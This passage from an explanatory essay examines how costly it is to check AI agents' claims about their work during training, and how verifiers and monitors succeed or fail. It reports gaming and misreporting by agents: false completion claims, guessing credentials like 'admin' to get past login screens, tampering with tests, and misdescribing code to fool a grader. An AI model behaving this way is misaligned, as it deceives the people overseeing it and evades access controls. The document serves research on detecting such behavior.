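# What it costs to check an AI agent's claims, and which claims training should check

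## Agents, reports and checks in training

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, over many steps. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing web service. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. When it stops, it writes a report of what it did and what is now true. A report consists of claims, such as "I ran the migration script" and "the service is healthy", each of which could be true or false on its own.

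People who hand over work like this mostly do not watch it happen. They use the report to decide what to accept and what to look at again. Later agents rely on reports too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent that resumes a long task in a new session depends on whatever account the earlier sessions left.

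It matters whether an agent's claims are true, and checking them takes work. A program can check some claims against a log, while others require somebody to restore a database or ask an expert to read the code. The amount of work matters most during training, because developers need verdicts on a very large number of attempts and because unchecked claims still influence what the model learns.

### How a check turns into a reward

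Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make its behavior in the high-scoring rollouts more likely. The task, the files and services the model uses, and the scoring procedure together form a training environment.

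The reward comes from a check, which is any procedure that returns a verdict on a claim. A check can be a program that runs a test suite, a second language model that reads the rollout, or a person. Papers often call a check a "verifier". In the simplest case, the claim is that the task is done, and the check examines the environment state, which is the condition of the files, databases and services once the agent has finished.

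Training often gives a whole rollout a single reward at the end. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that this can reinforce anything that happened in a high-reward rollout, including steps and sentences that no check examined. They separate the decision about what evidence a check may inspect from the decision about how finely it assigns reward. A check can read the full record of a rollout and still return one number, which reinforces or discourages a false sentence in the report along with a good repair in the code.

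A check can make two kinds of mistake: a false pass, when it accepts a false claim, and a false alarm, when it rejects a true one. Suppose a check accepts a fraction *f* of false claims and rejects a fraction *a* of true ones, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The average reward is then 1 − *a* for true claims and *f* for false ones, a difference of 1 − *a* − *f*. With *f* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect check. If the mistakes are random, they weaken the training signal, but it still favors true claims as long as *a* + *f* is less than 1.

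A check's mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. If the check always accepts one kind of false claim, then *f* is 1 for that kind and the advantage of truth is −*a*, so the false claim earns at least as much reward as the true one. If the false claim also takes less work, the model will produce it in more rollouts, and training will strengthen it. Developers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward by satisfying the check without doing what the check's designers wanted to measure.

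Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a case of this in its own training. The case appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model, and this one also covers training. A small fraction of the tasks in which the model operates a desktop computer started at a login screen and supplied no password. Rollouts in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123", or created new access keys to get past the screen, received more reward. An agent that stopped and reported the missing password presumably received none.

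Anthropic then tried Mythos 5.1 on other desktop tasks without that flaw. The model tried to guess credentials in every rollout, and in around 20% it went on to more serious tampering. Every other production Claude model in the comparison also guessed credentials, so the result does not show how much this one training run contributed. A wider audit found that about half of the company's computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it, and the company removed them from future runs until it could improve them. It had tested the environments before using them, but with older and weaker models that could not find the holes. A low false-pass rate measured with one model can greatly underestimate the rate for the next.

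False alarms can also distort training, because they take reward away for true statements. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the records of the work. In one report, the agent claimed that an install command had generated a certain file. According to the records, the file did not exist beforehand and the command succeeded, so human annotators accepted the claim, treating the file as a normal side effect of the command. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked that the file was there. An agent trained with such alarms may learn to add a pointless confirmation step or to leave the claim out.

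Leaving things out is also a hazard. In another of their cases, an agent listed seven places in an interface that had received a tooltip, but one of them, a chart button, had not. A good correction keeps the six places that did change and flags the button. Dropping the whole claim also removes the falsehood, but it loses information the user wanted, and a check that only penalizes false claims will score both versions the same. Yang and colleagues propose writing an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work, then testing whether the scoring distinguishes them.

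It can also be hard to tell which mistake one is looking at. The evaluator peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming rollouts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The flags were right, but the model's explanations at first made them look like bugs in the grader. The model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code by enough to change what the code did.

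### Success, truth and belief

People easily confuse three separate questions: whether the task succeeded, whether the report is true, and whether the agent believed what it wrote.

An agent that writes "I could not stop the timeouts, and two tests still fail" has failed at its task, but its report is truthful if both statements are true. An agent can also do the work properly and then misreport it. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10.

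False claims are more troublesome when they come with good work and real evidence. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so it had not delivered what the user asked for. Another reported production "deployed and healthy" when the health result came from an older version of the code and the new version was not yet running. Checking only the tests, or only the health of the service, would have missed both false claims. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the report separately from the task. Their detailed cases are good evidence of how reports go wrong, but they can't reliably show how often this happens because they come from conversations in which a user objected and the agent conceded.

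It is harder to determine what an agent believed, because an agent that misread the test output and an agent that never ran the tests can write the same sentence. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by defining overclaiming as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This definition requires no guess about intent, and it applies whether or not the task succeeded. Anthropic also scores intentional deception of users separately from false claims of completion.

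Checking whether a claim is true also takes different evidence from checking whether the agent believed it. Logs, files and fresh tests can settle whether a claim is true. To find out whether the agent knew it was false, someone has to study the agent's written reasoning or internal activity. Anthropic reports some knowing fabrication based on analyses of internal activity. The distinction matters less for a reward, because a penalty on false claims applies to careless and deceptive agents alike, and ordinary checks test truth rather than belief. Belief matters more for deciding how worried to be and for predicting what an agent will do when no check is running.

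### One report with eight claims

This section uses one invented example throughout. A company asks a maintenance agent to stop the timeouts in its order service and to finish moving some data from an old database column to a new one. The data is moved by a migration script, a program that changes the layout of a database. The agent suspects that the timeouts come from the connection pool, the set of open database connections the service keeps for reuse, and changes one of the pool's settings. The agent's report contains eight claims.

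| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| 1. I ran the migration script. | The log of the agent's tool calls, with the command and its result. |
| 2. I changed only one configuration file. | A comparison of all the files before and after the run. |
| 3. All tests pass. | A run of the full test suite on the final version of the code. |
| 4. The timeouts came from the connection pool, and this change fixes them. | Reproducing the timeouts, then applying and undoing this one change under the same load. |
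| 5. Last night's backup can be restored. | Restoring it on a spare machine and comparing the data. |
| 6. No other service uses the old column. | A search through the code, queries and scheduled jobs of every other service. |
| 7. The new code is easy to maintain. | The judgement of engineers who know the system, or experience of changing the code later. |
| 8. Load will fall next week. | Next week's load figures. |

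Each of these claims takes the agent only a few words, whether it is true or false. An agent can write "all tests pass" without running any tests. The effort needed to check a claim depends on what it says, not on its length. Checking the claim about the migration script takes one log entry, while checking the claim about the old column means searching code that belongs to other teams. No one can check the claim about next week's load today.

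Making a claim true also takes the agent work. Getting every test to pass, for example, may take a long stretch of debugging. Smyth and colleagues suggest that doing the work and reporting it done usually go together on easy tasks, but less often as tasks get harder or more tedious, because finishing the work takes more effort while claiming to have finished still takes little. They offer this as a possible explanation for overclaiming and did not test it. They do cite a consistent diagnosis from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on tasks that could not be done and rewarding honest admissions of failure. That may have helped, but the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of the file reviews they had left incomplete.

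### What developers measure

Developers now track false claims of this sort in their own models. Anthropic ran a classifier over training rollouts from every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.6, to flag those where the final self-report contradicts what the model did. On a set of environments that the earliest of these models had also trained in, the classifier flagged 0.59% of rollouts for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates for more recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. Rates across each model's full training mix also fall over successive releases, but the mixes differ, so some of that decline may come from the environments.

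These percentages are best read as lower bounds, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. Yang and colleagues annotated reports from real coding sessions, also counting claims that went beyond the evidence, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. The two studies looked at different settings and, more importantly, used different definitions of a false claim, so the gap between 0.18% and 37% should not be read as a difference between models.

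Anthropic also runs an automated audit of each model. In about 4,100 sessions, one model sets up a scenario and probes the model under study, and a judge model scores the transcript. One of several dozen scores is for "false completion claims", where the model claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate of these than earlier models. The absolute scores depend heavily on which scenarios the auditors chose, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. The judge was a Claude model, Mythos 5, and could share blind spots with the models it scored.

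Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, and that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, also reports overclaiming.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, after that card. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model has the best overall results so far on the automated audit, and the company has widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a useful test because the only true report an agent can give is that it failed. Anthropic upgraded Fable and Mythos again in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a couple of days' work on an unfinished benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of rollouts and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%, but that the two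 seemed to overclaim about equally. The evaluator calls these results very tentative.

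## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is harder

Checking a piece of work can be harder than doing it, though people often assume it is easier. If checking were always easier, a developer who could afford to run an agent could also afford to check everything in its reports. Researchers call the difference between producing and checking the generation-verification gap, but they use the term for at least three things: how hard a problem is to solve compared with checking a solution, how well a model produces answers compared with judging them, and how much it costs to make a claim true compared with checking it. Evidence about one often does not apply to the others.

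### Solving a problem and checking a solution

The oldest sense in which checking is easier than producing comes from the theory of computation. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems like this where, roughly, every "yes" answer has evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. For a sudoku, the witness is the completed grid. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a witness. "Quickly" here describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, not how long any one problem takes.

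The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, a clever method can always replace the long search. Most researchers think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that the question is an example of itself, because it is extremely hard to solve, yet mathematicians could recognize a solution if they saw one.

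The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

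Several commenters replied that this compares unlike tasks. Writing one halting program is easy, but so is checking a simple one, since a program with no loops or recursive calls plainly halts. One commenter imagined asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can request a taller pile. Likewise, anyone who receives a program too complicated to check can reject it.

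This works less well against an adversary. A further reply pointed out that an adversary looks for inputs that fool the checker and needs only one, so the checker has to be right about every possible input. By this argument, it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Reinforcement learning can create the same pressure without any hostile intent, as it did in Anthropic's flawed desktop tasks.

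The commenter who had proposed the pile of sand answered that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation useful, even if some problems are missed. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is also much easier than finding it. The commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and people could confirm what it found.

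Another commenter objected that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never establishes that none remain. This limit applies to the maintenance agent's claim that no other service uses the old column. A single query that reads the column refutes the claim, and an engineer can confirm that query in seconds. If the claim is true, no comparable piece of evidence proves it, so somebody has to search all the other services.

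Some claims become much easier to check if the producer supplies evidence. One commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to make one by multiplying two large primes, but very hard to recognize one from the product alone. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Hillel Wayne makes a similar point about halting programs in the newsletter *Computer Things*. If the producer states that a program halts within *N* steps, the checker can run it for that many steps to confirm the claim, though this may still take a long time if *N* is large. An agent can likewise attach a log entry or a test result to its claim, but only when such evidence exists.

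### What a claim costs to state, make true and check

Three kinds of work matter for an agent's report. The first is writing the sentence that asserts a claim. The second is making the claim true, starting from the situation the agent found. The third is reaching a verdict on the claim with a given reliability, which includes machine time and people's time.

Checking the maintenance agent's claim that all tests pass takes much less time than making it true. If the agent spent three hours debugging and the test suite runs in ten minutes, checking takes one eighteenth of the time. The claim that the repair is correct is a separate one, because a faulty repair may still pass the tests.

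An agent's claim that the timeouts came from the connection pool, and that a new setting fixes them, is harder to check than to produce. Changing the setting takes a minute. To check the claim, an engineer has to copy the service, put it under realistic load until the timeouts appear, then apply and undo the change several times to rule out coincidence. If that takes four hours, checking the claim takes 240 times as long as changing the setting.

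The agent can state either claim in seconds. By making the claim without doing the work, it saves about three hours on the tests and a minute on the setting. The effort needed to check these claims determines how many of them the developer can look into, and the effort needed to do the work is a poor guide to how much checking will take.

The AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples across this range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing its benefits would take years.

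Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition answer, and good tests can replace a tedious reading of the code. This matters in training, where the same task comes up many times. If engineers spend 40 hours building a load test for the order service and use it on 10,000 rollouts, the preparation comes to about 14 seconds per rollout, though the test still takes time to run on each one.

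From examples like these, Wei derives "verifier's law", which holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the results. Wei lists five conditions:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast to verify.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scalable to verify.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
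4. **Low noise.** The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. **Continuous reward.** It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

The claim about the migration script meets the first four almost perfectly. The claim that the new code is easy to maintain fails the first, because engineers disagree about what "easy to maintain" means. The forecast about next week's load fails the second. The claim about the timeouts has an objective answer, but checking it takes hours and gives a noisy result.

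Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed for it, and that most of these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. As Wei also observes, benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The word "proportional" is also loose, since Wei does not propose a scale for measuring either quantity.

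The law is also about tasks, whereas a report mixes claims of different kinds. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or whether its backups can be restored. An agent trained only on the visible part may become good at that part and unreliable about the rest.

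### How well models judge answers

Developers often use a language model as the check, sometimes the same model that did the work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for this case. A generator *G* writes answers *y* to questions *x*, and each answer has a true quality, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *J*(*G*) is the average quality of the generator's answers. A checker *V*, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score *s*, and a function *w* turns scores into weights. The weights produce a new distribution of answers, *G*′:

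*G*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *G*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*s*(*x*, *y*))

In the simplest case *w* is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so *G*′ is what remains once the rejected answers are gone. The gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G*′) − *J*(*G*)

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question and then averages the results.

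The check from the previous section accepts a fraction *f* = 0.2 of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *a* = 0.1 of right ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time on a question, then out of 100 answers the check keeps 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the remaining answers are right. The gap between this and the generator's 60% is 0.27, and dividing it by the generator's error rate of 0.40 gives a relative gap of about 0.68. For any generator that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, filtering helps exactly when *a* + *f* is less than 1. Under the same condition, a reward based on a check that makes random mistakes is still higher on average for true claims than for false ones.

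Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models and had models score them. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. With some ways of asking for the verdict, the relative gain grew steadily with the amount of computation used to pre-train the model. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, apparently because a model that does not know an answer cannot recognize it either.

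Even when a problem is computationally easier to check than to solve, a model may not gain from checking its own solutions, because it still has to be able to carry out the check. Sudoku is a textbook case of easy checking, but when *Mind the Gap* tested four Qwen-2 models on 288 four-by-four puzzles, three gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Only the largest improved substantially, from 9% right to about 26%. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* makes the related objection that the classical argument should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval rather than by reasoning. The models in *Mind the Gap* are old now, so its specific thresholds are mostly of historical interest.

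More recent models still have trouble judging their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Arihant Jain tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers can be graded exactly. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one for only 36 (41.9%).

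The model's judgment still helped. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, which implies that a single random solution would have been right about 35% of the time. Choosing among its own solutions therefore gained the model about seven points, a positive gap by Song and colleagues' definition, but it missed about thirteen more. Jain found that this shortfall was larger for the stronger generator. That is compatible with the older finding that the relative gap grows with scale, because the gains a model makes by choosing and the gains it misses can grow together.

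Jain also tried outside checkers. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse than the model's own choice. These differences amount to only three and two problems out of 86, so they are only suggestive. Other work also supports using a different model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking across model families works better than self-checking, and that the benefit shrinks as the two models become more similar. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models as persistently weak at checking their own answers.

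Models can be better at checking facts than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers before the ability to recognize them.

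Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Part of this advantage comes from guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces an exact score. The source of the answers helps explain why the gap was near zero on trivia. The trivia models judged their own wrong answers, which they had already found plausible enough to write, while GPT 5.4 judged scores that somebody else had supplied.

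In the same study, when the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models began to produce the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A checker that relies on a model's memory may therefore accept a claim about a software library that was true last year but no longer is. Checking the claim against the library's current version avoids this problem.

Creative work has no exact answer to check against. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models wrote several stories and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. The chosen stories beat single attempts, by a larger margin for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. The final judge was another language model, GPT-5.2, so this result mostly shows that GPT-5.2 and the Qwen3 models judge stories similarly. However, people preferred stories from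 a model trained on such comparisons to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time.

The most important question for training is how well a fixed check works as the agent improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the generators on the same problems, so the drop is not due to the stronger model making its mistakes on harder problems. Their case studies suggest that weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones reason consistently from an early mistake.

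Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer. If the checker also accepts 32% of wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise accuracy to 82%. If it accepts 83% of wrong answers, accuracy would only reach 64%. A stronger generator needs less filtering, but the checker is likely to accept the mistakes it still makes.

Using a stronger checker does not always solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were clearly better checkers on medium-difficulty problems, but on hard mathematics problems their checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Checkers also rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. One likely reason is that they solved the problem themselves, got it wrong, and rejected the solution that disagreed with theirs. Most of the models are small by current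 standards, so the exact numbers will have changed. But Song and colleagues also found that a fixed checker helped less as generators grew stronger.

### Has checking become the harder part for coding agents?

Alibaba's Qwen team argue in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, but that this is now reversing for coding agents, which easily generate complex solutions that are harder to verify reliably. One reason they give is that people who ask for software often cannot state everything they want until they see what a wrong version left out, so any test or scoring guide measures only a stand-in for their intent. The other is that training then pushes the model to exploit the difference between the two. They conclude that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as their models improve.

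The team judge a check by three qualities. *Scalability* is whether it is cheap enough to use in training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent it captures. *Robustness* is whether it stays reliable on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to exploit it. They argue that most checks have only two of the three. Unit tests, which run small parts of a program and compare the results with expected ones, are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the user's intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but do not scale.

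Their main experiment used software repair tasks from public code repositories. The tests checked only the final code, so they could not distinguish an agent's own fix from a copy of the published one. Qwen-Turbo, the model being trained, passed in about 60% of all rollouts. In the 4.3% of rollouts where it retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time. Rollouts where it tampered with the tests or the scoring program had lower pass rates, possibly because the team had already worked to secure the environment.

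The team then added a monitor that read the log of each rollout, including its commands, network access and file edits. If the log showed a known trick, such as opening the original fix, the monitor reduced the reward. A reviewing agent regularly searched recent rollouts for new tricks and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. They divided passes into "hacked", which triggered the monitor, and "clean", which did not.

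| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

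Hacked passes almost disappeared and clean passes rose by 20 points, but the total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

These figures have an important weakness because the same monitor penalized hacking during training and identified it in the results. If the model learned tricks that were not on the list, they would be counted as clean passes. The monitor also flagged behavior without establishing that the solution depended on it, so some of the hacked passes may have contained sound repairs. An independent review of a sample of clean passes would have made the result much more convincing.

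Even taken at face value, the experiment supports only part of the general claim. It gives good evidence that tests alone can reward the wrong thing, and that a check needs updating as the model changes. But the team did not compare the work of checking a solution with the work of producing one, so they did not show that checking now takes more. The monitor mostly used records the rollouts had already produced, which suggests that a check requiring fairly little extra work can sometimes fix a bad one.

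Their other experiments better support the idea that checking is hard when a request is open-ended. For web pages, judges that read the code and looked at screenshots rewarded the model for writing longer and longer code. The team replaced them with a judge that clicked through the running page, but planned all its clicks in advance because a fully interactive judge would have cost too much. Checking these pages was much harder than in Wei's example, where a layperson quickly confirms that a website works.

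The Qwen team had agents judge entire programs written from a description, with up to four candidates for each of 104 tasks. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the top candidate 70% of the time, and its choices scored on average only about 5 points out of 100 below the best available. Under earlier versions of the judging instructions, some judges read the code without running it, and some repaired it before grading it. More detailed instructions helped at first, but the longest version made most of the scores worse.

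The team scored these judges using each project's original tests as the correct answer. They acknowledge that such tests cover only a small part of what users want, so a judge that noticed a real fault outside the tests could lose marks for it. Their case for a reversal is therefore strongest for broad claims such as "this program does what you asked for", where even the standard for judging the checker is incomplete. It does not extend to a claim like "I ran the migration script", which a log entry can still settle however capable the agent becomes, as long as the agent cannot alter the log.

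## Splitting a report into claims and pricing each check

Suppose an agent writes "I ran the migration script and the service now works as you asked." We can check the first claim against a log entry, but to check the second we have to examine the service. Anyone who gives the whole sentence one verdict must either do the harder check or skip it. It makes more sense to split the report into claims and then decide how much effort to put into checking each one.

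### From a sentence to a set of verdicts

Getting from a written report to verdicts takes five steps:

1. Extract every statement that could be true or false.
2. Split compound statements until each piece could be false while the others are true.
3. Assign each claim a type, such as an action the agent took, a value in a file, or a cause.
4. Find the weakest evidence that would still settle the claim.
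5. Run the cheapest check that supplies this evidence.

Suppose the maintenance agent writes "I fixed the timeouts and tested the change". That sentence contains or implies at least seven claims:

| Claim | Weakest evidence that would settle it | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the pool setting. | A comparison of the file before and after. | Milliseconds |
| The running service uses the new setting. | A query to the running service. | Seconds |
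| The agent ran the tests after its last edit. | The order of entries in the tool-call log. | Milliseconds |
| The tests passed. | The stored output of that run, if the agent could not alter it. | Milliseconds, or ten minutes to run them again |
| The tests cover the timeouts. | A reading of the tests by a model or an engineer. | Minutes |
| The timeouts no longer occur. | A run under realistic load. | An hour |
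| The new setting is the reason. | Applying and undoing the change several times under load. | Four hours |

Three of these checks can take milliseconds, and all three could pass while orders still time out. A developer who lacks the resources for the load test can run the quick checks and mark the remaining claims as unchecked, which is more informative than giving "fixed and tested" a single pass.

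The difficult step is deciding what a word like "fixed" commits the agent to. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to list the conditions that must hold for a claim to be true, and another to look for errors in the list. The second model looks for a situation where every condition holds but the claim is false, which means a condition is missing, and for one where the claim is true but a condition fails, which means the list is too strict. For example, if an agent says it fixed a timeout, a changed setting and a passing test suite are not enough, because the timeouts could still continue.

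The attacks don't catch everything. In one task, the instructions named three software libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing a standard Python module, although the benchmark had accepted the program.

A claim's type largely determines whether a program can check it. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) distinguishes four grounds for a claim: measurement, citation, inference and analogy. A program can compare a measurement with the stored value, or a quotation with its source, and get the same verdict every time. Checking an inference or an analogy often requires a model, whose verdict may change between runs. A successful check can still show less than a reader assumes. For example, finding a quotation in its source confirms the wording, but the source may be wrong.

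### Exact values to a program, interpretations to a model

Three recent designs carry out these steps in different ways. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a checker that judges an agent's work against a list of criteria. A language model called the investigator searches the records and the environment state with small queries and proposes factual claims. It submits each one as a triple (*x*, *t*, *ℓ*), where *x* is the claim, *t* is the type of evidence and *ℓ* is a locator, the exact location of the evidence. For the claim that a savings goal is $20,000, the locator is the path to that value in the budget data.

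Sauron then retrieves whatever is at that location. A program checks exact values against it. If the claim involves interpretation, such as that a document attributes overspending to one-off purchases, a separate model call decides whether the passage fully supports it. This call sees only the claim and the passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. Sauron rejects a claim if it cannot retrieve the source, and accepts a verdict on a criterion only when confirmed claims support it.

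Some criteria require both the records and the environment state. In one example, an agent saved a report with an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved during the run added up to $1,832.48. Neither number looks wrong by itself, so a checker has to compare them to find the error.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. They measured F1, which combines the share of a checker's flags that are right with the share of failures it finds. Sauron scored 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its model. The next-best checker, Gandalf, scored 0.92. Gandalf inspects the environment state but not the log. Checking the whole set cost $298 with Sauron, or about 12 cents per criterion, and $388 with Gandalf.

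The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each was worth:

- Without access to the log, F1 fell by 0.15.
- Without any checking of the investigator's claims, costs fell by 40% and F1 by 0.03.
- Sending exact values to the model instead of a program made almost no difference, partly because few of the claims were exact.
- Investigating each criterion separately, instead of grouping those that share evidence, raised the cost by 63%.

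Checking claims as a group can take less work than checking each one separately, because once a checker has found the log entry for a test run, it can use that entry for several claims.

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judges' on 65 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In this setting, wording the criteria more carefully would have removed more errors than improving the search. The researchers did not use Sauron as a reward, and a model trained against it might learn to write text that misleads Sauron's model-based checks.

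### Evidence from the record or from the delivered state

Sun and colleagues turn each claim into obligations, which are conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. They label each obligation with the minimum evidence needed to settle it. The label is "record" if the log of tool calls is enough, and "world" if the checker has to examine the environment state the agent left behind. The log alone can neither confirm nor refute a "world" obligation. For example, it may show that the agent wrote a configuration file, but a later command may have overwritten that file.

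The most important claim in a report is usually that the task is done. A model writes the obligations for this claim from the task statement and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's report or work, so the agent cannot reduce the task to "the provided tests pass" by describing it that way. If the log is the only evidence for the final outcome, the system withholds a pass.

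The researchers used this system to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. It chose a successful attempt for 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method that uses the same model to score each attempt. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and on those the system chose a successful attempt for 30, compared with 24 for the scoring method. The true advantage may be smaller, because the researchers counted a task as a success if any top-ranked attempt had passed, and a system with a handful of verdicts produces more ties than one with fine-grained scores. A scoring method with a different model chose a successful attempt for about 28 of the 36.

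Checking an attempt also took longer than generating it. Generation took about three minutes and cost $0.02, while checking took tens of minutes, although a simpler check might have been enough for many of the tasks.

The extra work sometimes found faults that the benchmark missed. One attempt had received full marks for a fast program that computes eigenvalues, a standard matrix calculation. The checker tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the program's answer violated the condition stated in the task. The agent's own stress test had shown a failure of this kind, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

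Examining the environment state does not help if the agent produced what the checker compares its answer with. In a database recovery task, the checker compared the agent's answer with the database the agent had repaired, and passed a wrong solution. A stronger model in the same system made the same mistake.

### Claims that arrive with their evidence

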